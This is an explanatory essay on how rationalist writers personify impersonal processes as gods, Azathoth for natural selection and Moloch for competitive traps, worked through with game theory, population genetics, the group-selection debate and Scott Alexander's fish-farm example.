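# Moloch, Azathoth and the Personification of Processes Nobody Controls

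## Background: harms without a culprit and the gods named for them

Personification means describing something that is not a person as if it had wants, plans or a character. People do this with storms, markets and old cars, mostly without noticing. Since 2007, several writers in the rationalist community, an online movement focused on clear reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, have done it deliberately, using the names of gods. They call natural selection Azathoth, after a mindless deity in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. They use Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible, as the name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They chose these names because they think people keep looking for somebody in charge of processes that nobody controls.

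Some outcomes persist although everyone who helps produce them would rather be rid of them. At a concert, the front row stands for a better view, the row behind stands because it can no longer see, and soon everyone is standing, less comfortable and with about the same view as before. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) retells a joke from *Principia Discordia*, a mock scripture of the 1960s, in which a man complains to a goddess about war and injustice. She asks what is wrong with that if it's what people want, he protests that everybody hates it, and she tells him that in that case they should stop. Her advice is sound for humanity as a whole but nearly useless to any one person, because anyone who stops alone usually ends up worse off. That leaves the question of who or what keeps such outcomes going.

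### Coordination failure and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory partly explains how harm can occur without a culprit. In a coordination failure, everyone involved would prefer another available outcome, but no one can reach it by acting alone. For example, when an audience is standing, any spectator can sit down, but one who sits alone will see other people's backs.

The standard small model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are one player's payoffs, and the other player's are symmetric.

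| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an argument for defecting. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection therefore "strictly dominates", meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. Both players can follow this reasoning, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

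Neither player has to be malicious or stupid for this to happen. The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so the 5 could be 500. A promise doesn't help much, since a player who believes the other's promise still gains 2 by breaking their own. Players who expect to meet again are more able to cooperate, because each can punish a defection later, but in a single round something has to change the payoffs for them to cooperate.

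If an enforcer takes 3 points from anyone who defects, defecting against a cooperator pays 2, which is less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector pays −2, which is less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, though the players are as selfish as before. Any fine above 2 would work, since 2 is the most a player can gain by switching to defection.

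Richard Ngo's *Meditations on Mot* (2023) is a dialogue that answers Alexander's essay by inventing a rival god for the lack of technology. One character objects to the term "coordination failure" because it implies a threshold between enough coordination and too little. He compares it to calling a car a failure of technology if it can't exceed 80 miles per hour, even though building a slower car also takes an enormous amount of know-how. His larger point is that better arrangements are rarely available ready-made. People have to win trust, agree on standards, balance interests, and then fix whatever goes wrong with the first version.

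That calls into question what "available" means in the definition. In the table, the better outcome is one cell away. In an arms race, somebody has to draft a treaty and find a way to check that the other side is keeping it, and there may be no treaty that both sides would accept. One reader of *Meditations on Mot* pointed out that "coordination" can mean any pattern in what a group of people do together, or only a pattern that serves them. A market coordinates the owners of fish farms around a shared lake quite efficiently, but they may still poison the lake. The definition above survives Ngo's complaint if it is used to compare two particular outcomes, but it is much less reliable for grading a whole society.

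### Incentives and replacement

The prisoner's dilemma assumes players who look at payoffs and choose. Many processes produce order without any such choice, and natural selection is the obvious example. Genes that cause more copies of themselves to reach the next generation become more common in a population. As Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses in *An Alien God* (2007), no outside force decides which genes deserve to spread.

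Order can arise without a planner in two ways, through incentives or through replacement. With incentives, people notice what benefits them and adjust. With replacement, the variants that do worse shrink or vanish and the others remain, so nobody needs to notice anything. Philosophers call these equilibrium processes and filtering processes, respectively. They are easy to confuse because they can produce the same result at the same speed.

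In an invented town, one garment job in ten pays badly. In one version, the badly paying firms are cheaper, so they grow by 10 percent a year while the decent firms stay the same size. No owner changes policy or becomes greedier. Badly paid jobs make up about 10.9 percent of the total after a year and, if nothing intervenes, a majority after 24 years. In another version, every firm stays the same size, but each year owners look at their rivals and cut the pay for one decent job in a hundred. After a year, badly paid jobs again make up 10.9 percent of the total.

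There is a formula that keeps the two apart. The blogger niplav (2019) maintains an online list of "rationalist gods", and the entry for Azathoth contains no myth at all, only the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average z = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

In the garment town, z is 1 for a badly paid job and 0 for a decent one, so the average of z is the share of bad jobs. The factor by which a job's firm grows in a year is w, and w̄ is its average. The covariance cov(w, z) measures how much growth and bad pay vary together. Δz is a change in pay inside a firm, and E is the average over all jobs.

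When the cheap firms outgrow the others, the first term is the covariance divided by w̄, 0.009 / 1.01, or about 0.0089. The second term is zero because no firm changes its pay. When owners imitate their rivals instead, the first term is zero because all firms grow at the same rate, and the second is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The first term measures replacement and the second measures adjustment, but the average changes by almost the same amount in both cases, so someone who tracks only the average could barely distinguish them.

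The difference affects which remedies work. An appeal to the owners' consciences might work where owners are copying each other. Where decent firms are losing ground to low-wage ones, the appeal changes nothing unless it reaches the people who run the low-wage firms, because the decent firms' owners already mean well. A minimum wage would work in both cases.

Real cases mix adjustment and filtering. Shoppers adjust to prices and retailers adjust to shoppers, but the result filters the factories that supply the retailers, because the expensive ones lose their orders and close.

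### "Eldritch analogies"

LessWrong's *Eldritch Analogies*, a topic page on the rationalist community's main forum, supplies the usual label for giving such processes the names of gods. ("Eldritch", meaning weird and sinister, is one of Lovecraft's favourite words.) By its definition an eldritch analogy links an impersonal social or physical dynamic to the name of a deity from mythology or fiction. The page lists twenty posts, the earliest from 2007 and the latest from November 2025. Five of the figures matter most:

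- Azathoth (2007) is Yudkowsky's name for natural selection.
- Gnon (2013) is the philosopher Nick Land's name for reality itself, whose constraints hold whatever anyone believes.
- Moloch (2014) is Alexander's name for competition in which people sacrifice what they value to keep up with rivals who already have.
- Elua (2014) is the god whom Alexander sets against Moloch, an ally of humanity who stands for art, love and community.
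- Pythia (2025) is the name that a writer called plex uses for power seeking that has shed every other value.

The gods represent different kinds of things. Azathoth covers only replacement, since genes don't respond to incentives. Moloch covers both replacement and incentives, because Alexander uses the name for animals that outbreed and replace each other as well as for officials who chase donations. Gnon is broader than either, and Elua isn't a harmful process.

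The names also change meaning from writer to writer. niplav quotes two uses of Cthulhu, another of Lovecraft's monsters. In 2009, the political blogger Mencius Moldbug used the name for a slow drift of politics to the left. Five years later, the blogger ozymandias271 made Cthulhu the god of ideas that spread because they are catchy rather than true.

One entry on the same list represents harm caused by successful coordination rather than failed coordination. Nggwal, a figure William Buckner wrote about in 2019, stands for men who cooperate extremely well, even across enemy communities, to do destructive things to themselves and others.

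### What the dispute is about

Villain framing is the habit of explaining a harm by an enemy who intends it, for example by saying that rents are high because landlords are greedy or that a war drags on because the generals enjoy it. A structural explanation instead accounts for the outcome by incentives, rules and selection, without appealing to anyone's intentions. Sometimes the villain is real, as when companies fix prices in secret, and what looked like bad luck can turn out to be somebody's plan. The god-figures are meant for cases where no such plan exists but people keep looking for one.

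Defenders of these names say they help people stop looking for someone to blame. Alexander thinks that picturing the system as an agent makes it obvious how little the system resembles one. One reader wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Alexander's essay had taught them that much of what is wrong with the world is nobody's fault, and credited the name Moloch in particular with changing their view.

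Critics think that blaming Moloch repeats part of the mistake it was meant to correct. In Ngo's dialogue, the more sceptical speaker grants that blaming Moloch instead of each other is progress. But he says it still gives people an enemy to find and kill, so they look for a silver bullet when the job is closer to engineering. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop treating it as a cause of anything. A different criticism, from the opposite side, is that blaming Moloch excuses the people who signed the orders. Alexander leaves himself open to this when he writes that in cut-throat industries Moloch sets business practices and nobody else has any choice.

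Much of the evidence is readers' testimony, which conflicts. One reader credited the name, but a commenter on *Meditations on Mot* found Alexander's discussion of competition interesting and the Moloch material a weird distraction from it. Comparing the same explanation with and without the god would settle more, and there are at least four things to compare.

Yudkowsky holds that a theory is worth something only for what it rules out, and that standard applies to Azathoth, his own name for evolution. Someone who has learned something from "Moloch" should be able to predict that pay will hold up where workers can easily leave and fall where they can't, rather than use the name afterward to explain whatever pay did. Describing a process as if it wants things may still help people predict it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his "intentional stance" on how well people can predict some systems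 by treating them as rational agents.

Personifying a process can also lead readers to false inferences. Gods in stories have a single will, plan ahead and can strike bargains, but processes don't. Yudkowsky chose a blind, idiot god, which prevents some of these mistakes. Moloch is riskier because, in Alexander's telling, he offers power in exchange for whatever his worshippers love most. If readers come away expecting foresight or malice from a process, that is a problem for defenders of personification, however vivid the image.

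Blame is harder to score. It seems reasonable to ask what each person could have done differently and what they would have lost by doing it. In the table above, a player can cooperate with a defector but gives up one point by doing so. For a garment firm on the edge of bankruptcy, "no choice" may be nearly true. It is much less true of a firm with high profit margins, or of the legislator who could set a minimum wage. A god-figure handles blame well if people who use it stop hating the struggling firm but still press the legislator to act.

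How readers picture the problem may also affect the remedies they propose. Those who picture an enemy may look for a single action that would defeat it, while those who picture the payoff table have more mundane questions to answer, such as who collects the fine and what that person could gain by not enforcing it.

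## Azathoth: a mindless god used to correct mistakes about evolution

Yudkowsky wrote *An Alien God* for people who accept evolution but misunderstand it. He suspects that many of them have stopped believing in a creator but now think of evolution as if it were one. His example is Storm, a heroine of the X-Men films who gains the power to throw lightning bolts through a single mutation. Audiences accept this because they think of evolution as a force that uses mutations to give living things purpose. He spends most of the essay arguing against that idea, and introduces Lovecraft's Azathoth only near the end, as an image to replace it.

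### Foxes, wasps and the Evolution Fairy

Yudkowsky starts from the appearance of design, as the theologian William Paley did. Paley argued that anyone who finds a watch in a desert can infer a watchmaker. A fox's jaws suit it for catching rabbits, and a rabbit's legs suit it for escaping foxes. It would be odd for one designer to make both, since nobody builds a toaster oven with one part to carry electricity to the coils and another to keep it out. Several rival gods would explain the fox and the rabbit better than a single god would, and Yudkowsky wonders whether anyone has cited this as evidence for Hinduism.

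Evolution also produces needless suffering. An ichneumon wasp stings a caterpillar so that it can't move, and the wasp's larvae eat the caterpillar alive. Darwin wrote that he could not believe a kind and all-powerful God had designed this. Numbing the prey as well as paralysing it would take the wasp almost no extra effort. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. They have finished breeding by then, so a quick death wouldn't reduce the number of gene copies they pass on. A person in charge of elephants could easily be persuaded to give them one, but nobody is in charge, and nothing makes a kindness spread if it doesn't change how many copies of a gene reach the next generation.

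The rattlesnake's rattle illustrates the most common mistake. The biologist George Williams remarked that many non-biologists think rattles grow on rattlesnakes for the benefit of people. For that to be true, genes for rattles would have to become more common among rattlesnakes because rattles protected people. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that rattles spread because snakes with better rattles survive more often, perhaps because large animals avoid stepping on them, or because a dog attacks the noisy tail instead of the head.

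He invents the Evolution Fairy to represent the mistaken assumption that someone looks over nature, decides what would be a good idea and promotes the genes for it. Hardly anyone would admit to believing in her, but people reason as if she existed when they learn that "helpful" genes spread and forget to ask whom a gene has to help.

The human retina shows that evolution does not plan ahead. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back and the nerves come off the front, so the nerves have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. In some other animals, the nerves come off the back. An engineer could redesign the cells and the wiring together, but a mutation that turned the cells around without changing the wiring would blind the animal. Selection would remove that mutation even if it were a step towards a better eye.

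Yudkowsky describes evolution as a maker of living things that has no mind, plan or kindness and often works against itself. Yet it has surprisingly many of the properties that theologians give to God: it has no body, is present everywhere in nature, is billions of years old and was made by nobody. He argues that people who believed in a creator were closer to the truth than people who believed that mice formed by themselves out of straw and dirty shirts, because mutation is random but selection isn't. If evolution were a god, he concludes, it would be Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" who burbles at the centre of everything to a thin piping of flutes.

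Each adjective is meant to prevent a mistaken inference about evolution. A blind god can't look ahead, so nobody should expect evolution to produce an eye that needs two simultaneous changes. An idiot god can't follow an argument, so there is no point in pleading for the elephants. Readers should rule out malice as well as mercy, since both require some grasp of what the victim feels. The adjectives do less to prevent the mistake of treating evolution as a single thing. Lovecraft's Azathoth is a single being, and *The Haunter of the Dark* (1936) even calls him "Lord of All Things". Yudkowsky therefore has to explain that there are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations, with one for foxes and a different one for rabbits.

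### Selection with nobody selecting

The mechanism needs no god, idiot or otherwise. Take a population of organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. One in a hundred carries a variant, and the carriers leave 3 percent more offspring than the rest. The odds that a randomly chosen organism is a carrier are 1 to 99 at the start, and each generation multiplies those odds by 1.03. After t generations:

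odds = (1/99) × 1.03^t

The variant makes up 99 percent of the population when its odds reach 99 to 1. This requires 1.03^t = 99 × 99 = 9,801, so t = ln 9,801 / ln 1.03, or about 311.

| Generation | 0 | 100 | 200 | 311 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share carrying the variant | 1% | 16% | 79% | 99% |

That is less than a year for a microbe that divides once a day, and nearly eight thousand years for a species with a generation of 25 years. The calculation leaves out luck, which can wipe out a variant while it is still rare, and the number changes in species that reproduce sexually. The arithmetic is the same whether the 3 percent comes from sharper eyes, a thicker shell or a habit of eating the neighbours' eggs, and nobody compares the two variants and picks one.

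A gene spreads by increasing its total number of copies, whichever animals carry them. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes its carrier give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. A full brother has an even chance of having inherited the same gene, so copies of the gene lose 1 and gain 3 × ½ = 1.5 on average. The gene can therefore spread even though the giver ends up worse off. If the three units go to a first cousin, who has a one in eight chance of carrying the gene, the average gain is only 0.375, which is less than the 1 lost, and the gene dies out.

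The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said he would die for two siblings or eight first cousins. In *Levels of Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, Sinervo (1997) subtracts one for the life lost and adds a half for each of the two siblings saved, which gives zero. Saving one cousin as well would produce a net genetic gain.

"Shares half the genes" is slightly misleading here. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, written the same month, Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of a person's genes, yet nobody expects selection to favour dying for chimpanzees. The half refers to the genetic differences within a breeding population. A sister has an even chance of having inherited a variant that sets her sibling apart from other people.

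Genes can also spread while harming the animals that carry them. Sinervo describes one such gene in mice, the t-allele. A male with one t copy and one ordinary copy would normally pass each to half of his sperm, but 85 to 95 percent of his sperm carry t. Males with two t copies are sterile. The gene still spreads until sterile males become common enough to stop it. It does nothing for mice as a species, and no designer of mice would have included it.

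### The foxes that were supposed to hold back

Professional biologists have made the rattlesnake mistake too, with whole populations rather than a hiker as the supposed beneficiaries. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, also from November 2007, Yudkowsky uses one such case as a warning. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, describes Wynne-Edwards's version, in which animals sacrifice some of their own reproduction to keep the local group small enough for the land to feed.

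The argument for group selection has some plausibility. Suppose a species lives in many separate groups. Some groups breed without limit, eat all their food and starve. Groups that limit their breeding survive, and their young move into the territory the others have emptied. If this restraint has a genetic basis, it should spread from group to group.

The problem comes from competition within the group. Yudkowsky tells the story with foxes and rabbits, though he admits he has forgotten which species the real dispute was about. If some foxes have fewer cubs, any fox can eat the rabbits they spare, not just the cubs of restrained foxes. Williams and other critics objected at the time that a cheater who breeds freely can invade any group of restrained animals and do better there than anyone else.

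The arithmetic above also applies to a gene that is being lost. Suppose foxes with a gene for restraint have 3 percent fewer offspring than other foxes, and all foxes in the area share the spared rabbits equally. The ratio of foxes with the gene to foxes without it is then multiplied by 0.97 each generation, so the gene falls from 99 percent of the foxes to 1 percent in about 302 generations. The number of rabbits it saves doesn't change this, because the extra food increases both kinds of fox by the same proportion.

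Selection among individuals can produce what looks like restraint. A bird that lays four big eggs may raise more chicks than one that lays eight small ones, and selection will then favour laying four. This does nothing to protect the food supply, since each bird is still raising as many young as it can.

Yudkowsky doesn't say that real restraint is impossible. He gives the condition for it:

C / B < F_ST

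C is how much the animal that holds back loses, and B is how much others gain from its restraint. F_ST measures how closely related an average animal is to the neighbours who benefit. The same rule applies to the generous brother, who loses 1 while his brother gains 3, so C/B is one third, which is less than their relatedness of one half. Foxes that merely hunt in the same valley are usually much less related than brothers, so to satisfy the rule, restraint would have to harm the fox very little or help its neighbours enormously.

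He cites a simulation to show how narrow the conditions are for altruism to survive. Altruists in it lose 3 percent of their fitness, and all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish groups. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the dead. Under those fairly generous conditions, altruists and selfish animals coexist. Selfishness takes over completely if the groups have 50 members or if the fitness loss doubles to 6 percent. If the benefit to altruist groups is halved, selfish animals make up all or a large majority of the population. Once the fitness loss exceeds 10 percent, groups must have only about five members for altruism to survive.

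Observation settled the original dispute by showing that the animals did not hold back and that predator and prey populations crash together all the time. Yudkowsky argues that the group selectionists began with an attractive picture of nature in balance and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. Group selectionism also appeared in anthropology. Tooby recalls that Marvin Harris, in his early work, explained warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control that had spread because it benefited groups.

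### What Michael Wade's beetles did

Even if nature seldom meets the conditions for group selection, an experimenter can create them in a laboratory. Michael Wade's 1976 paper describes such an experiment on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He kept many separate populations and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next round of populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control series he did not select between populations, so selection acted only among individual beetles.

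*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the lines Wade had selected for large groups averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small groups averaged 20. The controls had meanwhile dropped from more than 200 adults to about 50. Competition among individuals alone had therefore cut the population by roughly three quarters. Selection between groups could prevent most of that decline or make it worse.

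By Yudkowsky's account, the small groups of beetles stayed small because the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", not because they had learned to restrain their breeding and live in peace. He calls this massively obvious in retrospect. The result fits the picture of evolution as Azathoth, a mindless god.

The paper doesn't report that result. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about Yudkowsky's view of nature, checked the reference and says in a footnote that he couldn't find it. In Wade's chart, adults from the small-group lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls did, and at about the same rates as adults from the large-group lines. Carlsmith found nothing about female larvae in particular, but he allows that Yudkowsky may have had a different paper in mind.

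The averages puzzled Wade as well, because the small-group lines equalled or beat the controls on the traits that should increase a population, yet had far fewer adults. He found the explanation by looking at the small-group populations one at a time. They differed significantly from each other on five of the nine traits he measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. As Wade put it, "there are many ways to achieve low population size", so pooling the populations had hidden these differences.

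Yudkowsky is right that selection for small groups produced cannibals in some populations, but wrong to present cannibalism as what the beetles did in general. Goldsby and colleagues report more cannibalism in the small-group lines and less in the large-group lines, which is closer to his version than the pooled chart is, but they don't mention the sex of the victims in their summary. Cannibalism is ordinary behaviour for this species, so selection only had to increase it. Flinn and Campbell found that over four days larvae ate 12 eggs, adult females seven and adult males two.

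The populations that laid fewer eggs are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky than the missing female larvae. He wrote that selection for small populations would "of course" not produce individuals who restrained their own breeding. Lower fecundity looks at least a little like restraint, which undermines the "of course", though it doesn't vindicate Wynne-Edwards because those beetles may only have been in poor condition. Yudkowsky accused the group selectionists of letting a taste for harmony determine their hypothesis. A taste for horror can presumably bias a writer in the same way, and one who has already decided that evolution resembles Azathoth has less reason to double-check a story about beetles eating female larvae.

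Selection among groups can also have pleasant results. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a long-standing defender of group selection, describes a case in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried two ways of breeding hens for more eggs. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell, because the best layers were the ones that bullied their cage-mates. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose by 160 percent in six generations. Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) adds that deaths from pecking fell from 68 percent to under 9 percent.

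The hens in each cage were sisters, so some biologists attribute the result to kinship. Wilson replies that they were sisters under both methods, so kinship can't explain the difference between the methods. Both points seem fair, because filling cages with sisters raises F_ST, and breeding from whole cages lets selection act on the benefits of peace.

The wider debate about group selection continues. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), Marín, Wade and colleagues identified 280 studies, 180 from the laboratory and 100 from the field. They counted a study as "support" if it measured selection at more than one level, and in some of the studies the individual level mattered more. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), Pinker argues that the idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. A review of undergraduate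 textbooks, *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* (2025), found that they mostly agree with him.

Yudkowsky conceded in 2007 that group selection had come back in a different form, but his main point doesn't depend on which side of that debate is right. Both sides hold that a trait must cause its own spread by some definite route, whether through its carriers, their relatives or their groups, so neither relies on the Fairy.

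### What the name adds

Azathoth is for people who can recite that evolution has no mind but still picture a kindly spirit that improves species, so that rabbits mate "to propagate their kind". People who can do the arithmetic don't need it. Telling the others to stop personifying evolution tends not to work. It might work better to give them a different person to picture, one whose defects match evolution's. Azathoth is better for this than Dennett's "Mother Nature", a friendlier shorthand for the same process, because foxes that limit their families for the common good sound plausible as Mother Nature's work but absurd as the work of a blind idiot.

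Azathoth is much better for ruling out evolutionary explanations than for supplying them. The image can't be used to predict whether an animal will give up food for a brother but not for a cousin, while the inequality C/B < F_ST can be used to answer that question with a number. The word "idiot" also leads people to expect shoddy work, though the same process that wired the retina backward produced an eye that sees very well.

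Yudkowsky's own language slips in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asks why people don't care about spreading their genes. His answer is good and entirely mechanical. Long before any animal could plan, selection favoured brains that found things such as fat, sugar and sex rewarding, because those things then went along with having descendants. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get more of what they already liked. Their descendants invented condoms and chocolate, and nobody had a concept of genetic fitness until the twentieth century.

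He tells this, though, as the story of a god with a "monomaniacal" obsession with fitness who failed to pass it on to his creatures. Readers might expect a god that obsessed to notice that his creatures use condoms. But in the arithmetic, the number of copies is just the total a biologist would get by counting.

The Azathoth comparison also evokes dread. *An Alien God* compares selection to water flowing downhill, "and equally benevolent". Water is as mindless as Azathoth and nobody finds it sinister, so the horror must come from something other than mindlessness. Carlsmith's essay helps to explain the source by distinguishing people who see ultimate reality as neutral from "pessimists and Lovecraftians", who may see it as horrifying. He also argues that someone who has stopped assuming that nature is good shouldn't assume that it is bad, because the claim that it is actively bad also needs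 evidence. Yudkowsky seems to agree in a piece on his brother's death, which Carlsmith quotes, where he says he does not believe the universe is evil.

A caterpillar with larvae inside it is horrible under any metaphor, but the name "Azathoth" extends that horror to all of evolution, including the parts that produced brothers who share food and parents who love their children. *An Alien God* adds to this effect by dwelling on the wasp and the starving elephant and giving the generous brother only a couple of sentences, though Yudkowsky ends it cheerfully, saying that he likes having a creator he can outwit. A reader who comes away feeling that nature is out to get us still believes in the Evolution Fairy, but now thinks she is hostile.

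The single name is most misleading about foxes and rabbits. A gene for speed spreads among foxes by outcompeting other fox genes, and among rabbits by outcompeting other rabbit genes. These are separate processes, and selection doesn't maximize any total across the two species. Both may get faster for a million years while the foxes catch exactly as many rabbits as before. Yudkowsky knows this, and calls his god "a many-splintered attention", but a reader who remembers only the name will remember one god with one aim. Even one god per population would be too few. Among mice with the t-allele, the gene spreads by getting into more than its share of the sperm, but males who inherit two copies have no offspring, so Azathoth has no single aim even for mice.

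## Moloch: one name for many kinds of trap

Moloch stands for several mechanisms, while Azathoth stands for only one. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander applies the name to polluters, auction bidders, hungry rats, cancer cells and the US Congress, and he argues that one principle unites them. If he is right, understanding one case makes the others easier to understand. If he is wrong, people who use the name may try a remedy that works on one kind of trap but not on the kind they face.

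### A god who may have been a sacrifice

The word, which English Bibles usually spell Molech, occurs eight times in the standard Hebrew text of the Bible. Five of these are in Leviticus, which forbids the Israelites to give their children to Molech, on penalty of stoning. Scholars took Molech for a foreign god until 1935, when Otto Eissfeldt pointed to inscriptions in Punic, the language of Carthage and a close relative of Hebrew. In Punic the same three consonants, mlk, refer to a kind of sacrifice. The inscriptions often pair mlk with the word for a lamb or a human being, to record what the worshipper offered. On Eissfeldt's reading, the biblical phrase translated "to Molech" means "as a molk-sacrifice".

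In the 1980s, John Day and George Heider defended the view that Molech was a god. They doubted that ancient commentators would have mistaken a sacrificial term for a god's name, and they noted that Leviticus condemns "whoring after" Molech, which sounds like desertion to a rival god. A growing number of scholars have sided with Eissfeldt since then, though others still dispute his reading, and his supporters disagree about which god received the children. If Eissfeldt was right, readers of the Bible personified a practice by mistake some two thousand years before Alexander used personification deliberately.

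The bull-headed idol with its arms stretched over a fire is a medieval addition. Jewish commentators probably took it from Greek accounts of child sacrifice at Carthage. Nineteenth-century writers used the name for wars and for the modern city. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), Moloch is a machine that devours workers instead of children. Allen Ginsberg got the idea from Lang, according to the Language Log post *Moloch's bargain* (October 2025). The second part of his poem *Howl*, written in 1955, repeats the name 39 times, in lines such as "Moloch whose mind is pure machinery! Moloch whose blood is running money!"

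Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a large part of it but doesn't quite fit. He reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it. He says nobody literally believes a Carthaginian demon causes everything, but he defends the name because people who try to picture the system as an agent notice how badly the picture fits. He doesn't explain how that is supposed to work, though one of his examples makes it fairly clear.

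### A thousand fish farms

The example first appeared in an older critique of libertarianism, which Alexander later reposted as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017) with a warning that it no longer fully reflected his views. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month, so with a thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs one, they all earn $700.

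Let n be the number of farms without a working filter. Then each month:

a farm with a filter earns 700 − n

a farm without one earns 1,000 − n

| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter | Each farm without one | Whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | | $0 | $0 |

An owner called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he is $299 better off. The other 999 owners lose $1 each, so the owners as a group are $700 worse off. Each remaining owner would also gain $299 by disconnecting, however many have already done so. Until 300 farms have disconnected, those without filters earn more than they did when every farm used one.

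By the time 400 owners have disconnected their filters, Steve is down to $600 a month and wants everyone to use filters again. Reconnecting alone would only cut his income to $301. He persuades everyone to sign a Filter Pact except an owner called Mike, who now earns $999 while the signers earn $699. The signers see Mike's profits and start disconnecting again. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter, and a fine of more than $299 a month would be enough.

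Alexander chose a lake because waste drifts across boundaries, so dividing it into private plots wouldn't help. Merging the farms would help, because a company with 301 farms pays $300 to run a filter on one of them and saves $1 on each of the 301, for a net gain of $1. Three companies that each owned a third of the lake would therefore run every filter out of self-interest, without needing an agreement or a ruler, though they might also start fixing the price of fish. The trap depends on how many separate owners there are as well as on how selfish they are.

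Alexander's defence of the name also works best here. If a gangster were ruining the lake and costing the owners $700,000 a month, he would presumably pocket the money, and the owners could offer him half of it to leave. On the lake, nobody pockets the lost money, so there is nobody to pay off. A reader who looks for a culprit and finds only the two formulas has learned what Alexander wanted to teach. He doesn't always follow the lesson himself. Late in the essay he calls competition and optimization "blind idiotic processes" but says in the same sentence that they "fully intend" to deny humanity even one galaxy.

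Slate Star Codex gives the northern cod fishery off Canada as a real example. Fishermen were worried by warnings that the stock would collapse, but none wanted to catch less because competitors would have taken the fish they left. The fishery collapsed in 1992 and put them out of business. Alexander thinks strict government quotas could have saved it. Canada already had quotas before the collapse, but officials had overestimated the number of fish and set the limits too high. A King of the Lake would also need an accurate estimate, in his case of how much waste the lake can take.

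### Sorting the fourteen examples

The fish farms are the third of fourteen examples in *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander ends most of them by saying that the solution is easy from a god's-eye view, but nobody within the system can bring it about. He divides the examples by how fierce the competition is. In the first ten, those who refuse to make a sacrifice fail. In the last four, something such as social stigma keeps the competition mild, so the result is large-scale waste but not ruin.

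Sorting the traps by mechanism gives different groups. A useful test is whether people would stay in the better outcome if they all started there.

| Mechanism | Alexander's examples | Would the better outcome last? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | two prisoners, fish farms, Congress | No, each party gains by defecting at once |
| Bidding war | dollar auction, two-income families, arms races, tax competition, corporate welfare | No, the first to raise a bid gets ahead cheaply |
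| Norm that enforces itself | education, science | Yes, if everyone expects it to |
| Replacement | rats, sweatshops, farming, cancer | Until a variant turns up that skips the sacrifice |

The fish farms are a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, since each owner earns more by disconnecting the filter, whatever the others do. Similarly, each member of Congress gains by winning favours for the home district at the expense of the rest of the country. This helps to explain how 9 percent of Americans could approve of Congress while 62 percent of those who knew who represented them approved of that person.

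In a dollar auction, the highest bidder gets a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Suppose the bids stand at $1.00 and 90 cents. The lower bidder loses 90 cents by stopping, or 10 cents by bidding $1.10 and winning. Then the other bidder faces the same choice, and the price can reach $10 through steps that each looked sensible. Parents compete like this for houses near good schools. If one family uses a second salary to bid more, others have to do the same, and every family ends up with the same house as before but one fewer parent at home.

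Arms races can go in either of two rows. If a country wants more weapons than its neighbour has, it is in a bidding war. If both would rather disarm than hold an advantage, and arm only because each expects the other to, the race is closer to a self-enforcing norm, and reliable inspections might end it.

Alexander's clearest case of such a norm, which he gives before the fourteen examples, is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Everyone hates this, but obeying is safest as long as they expect each other to obey.

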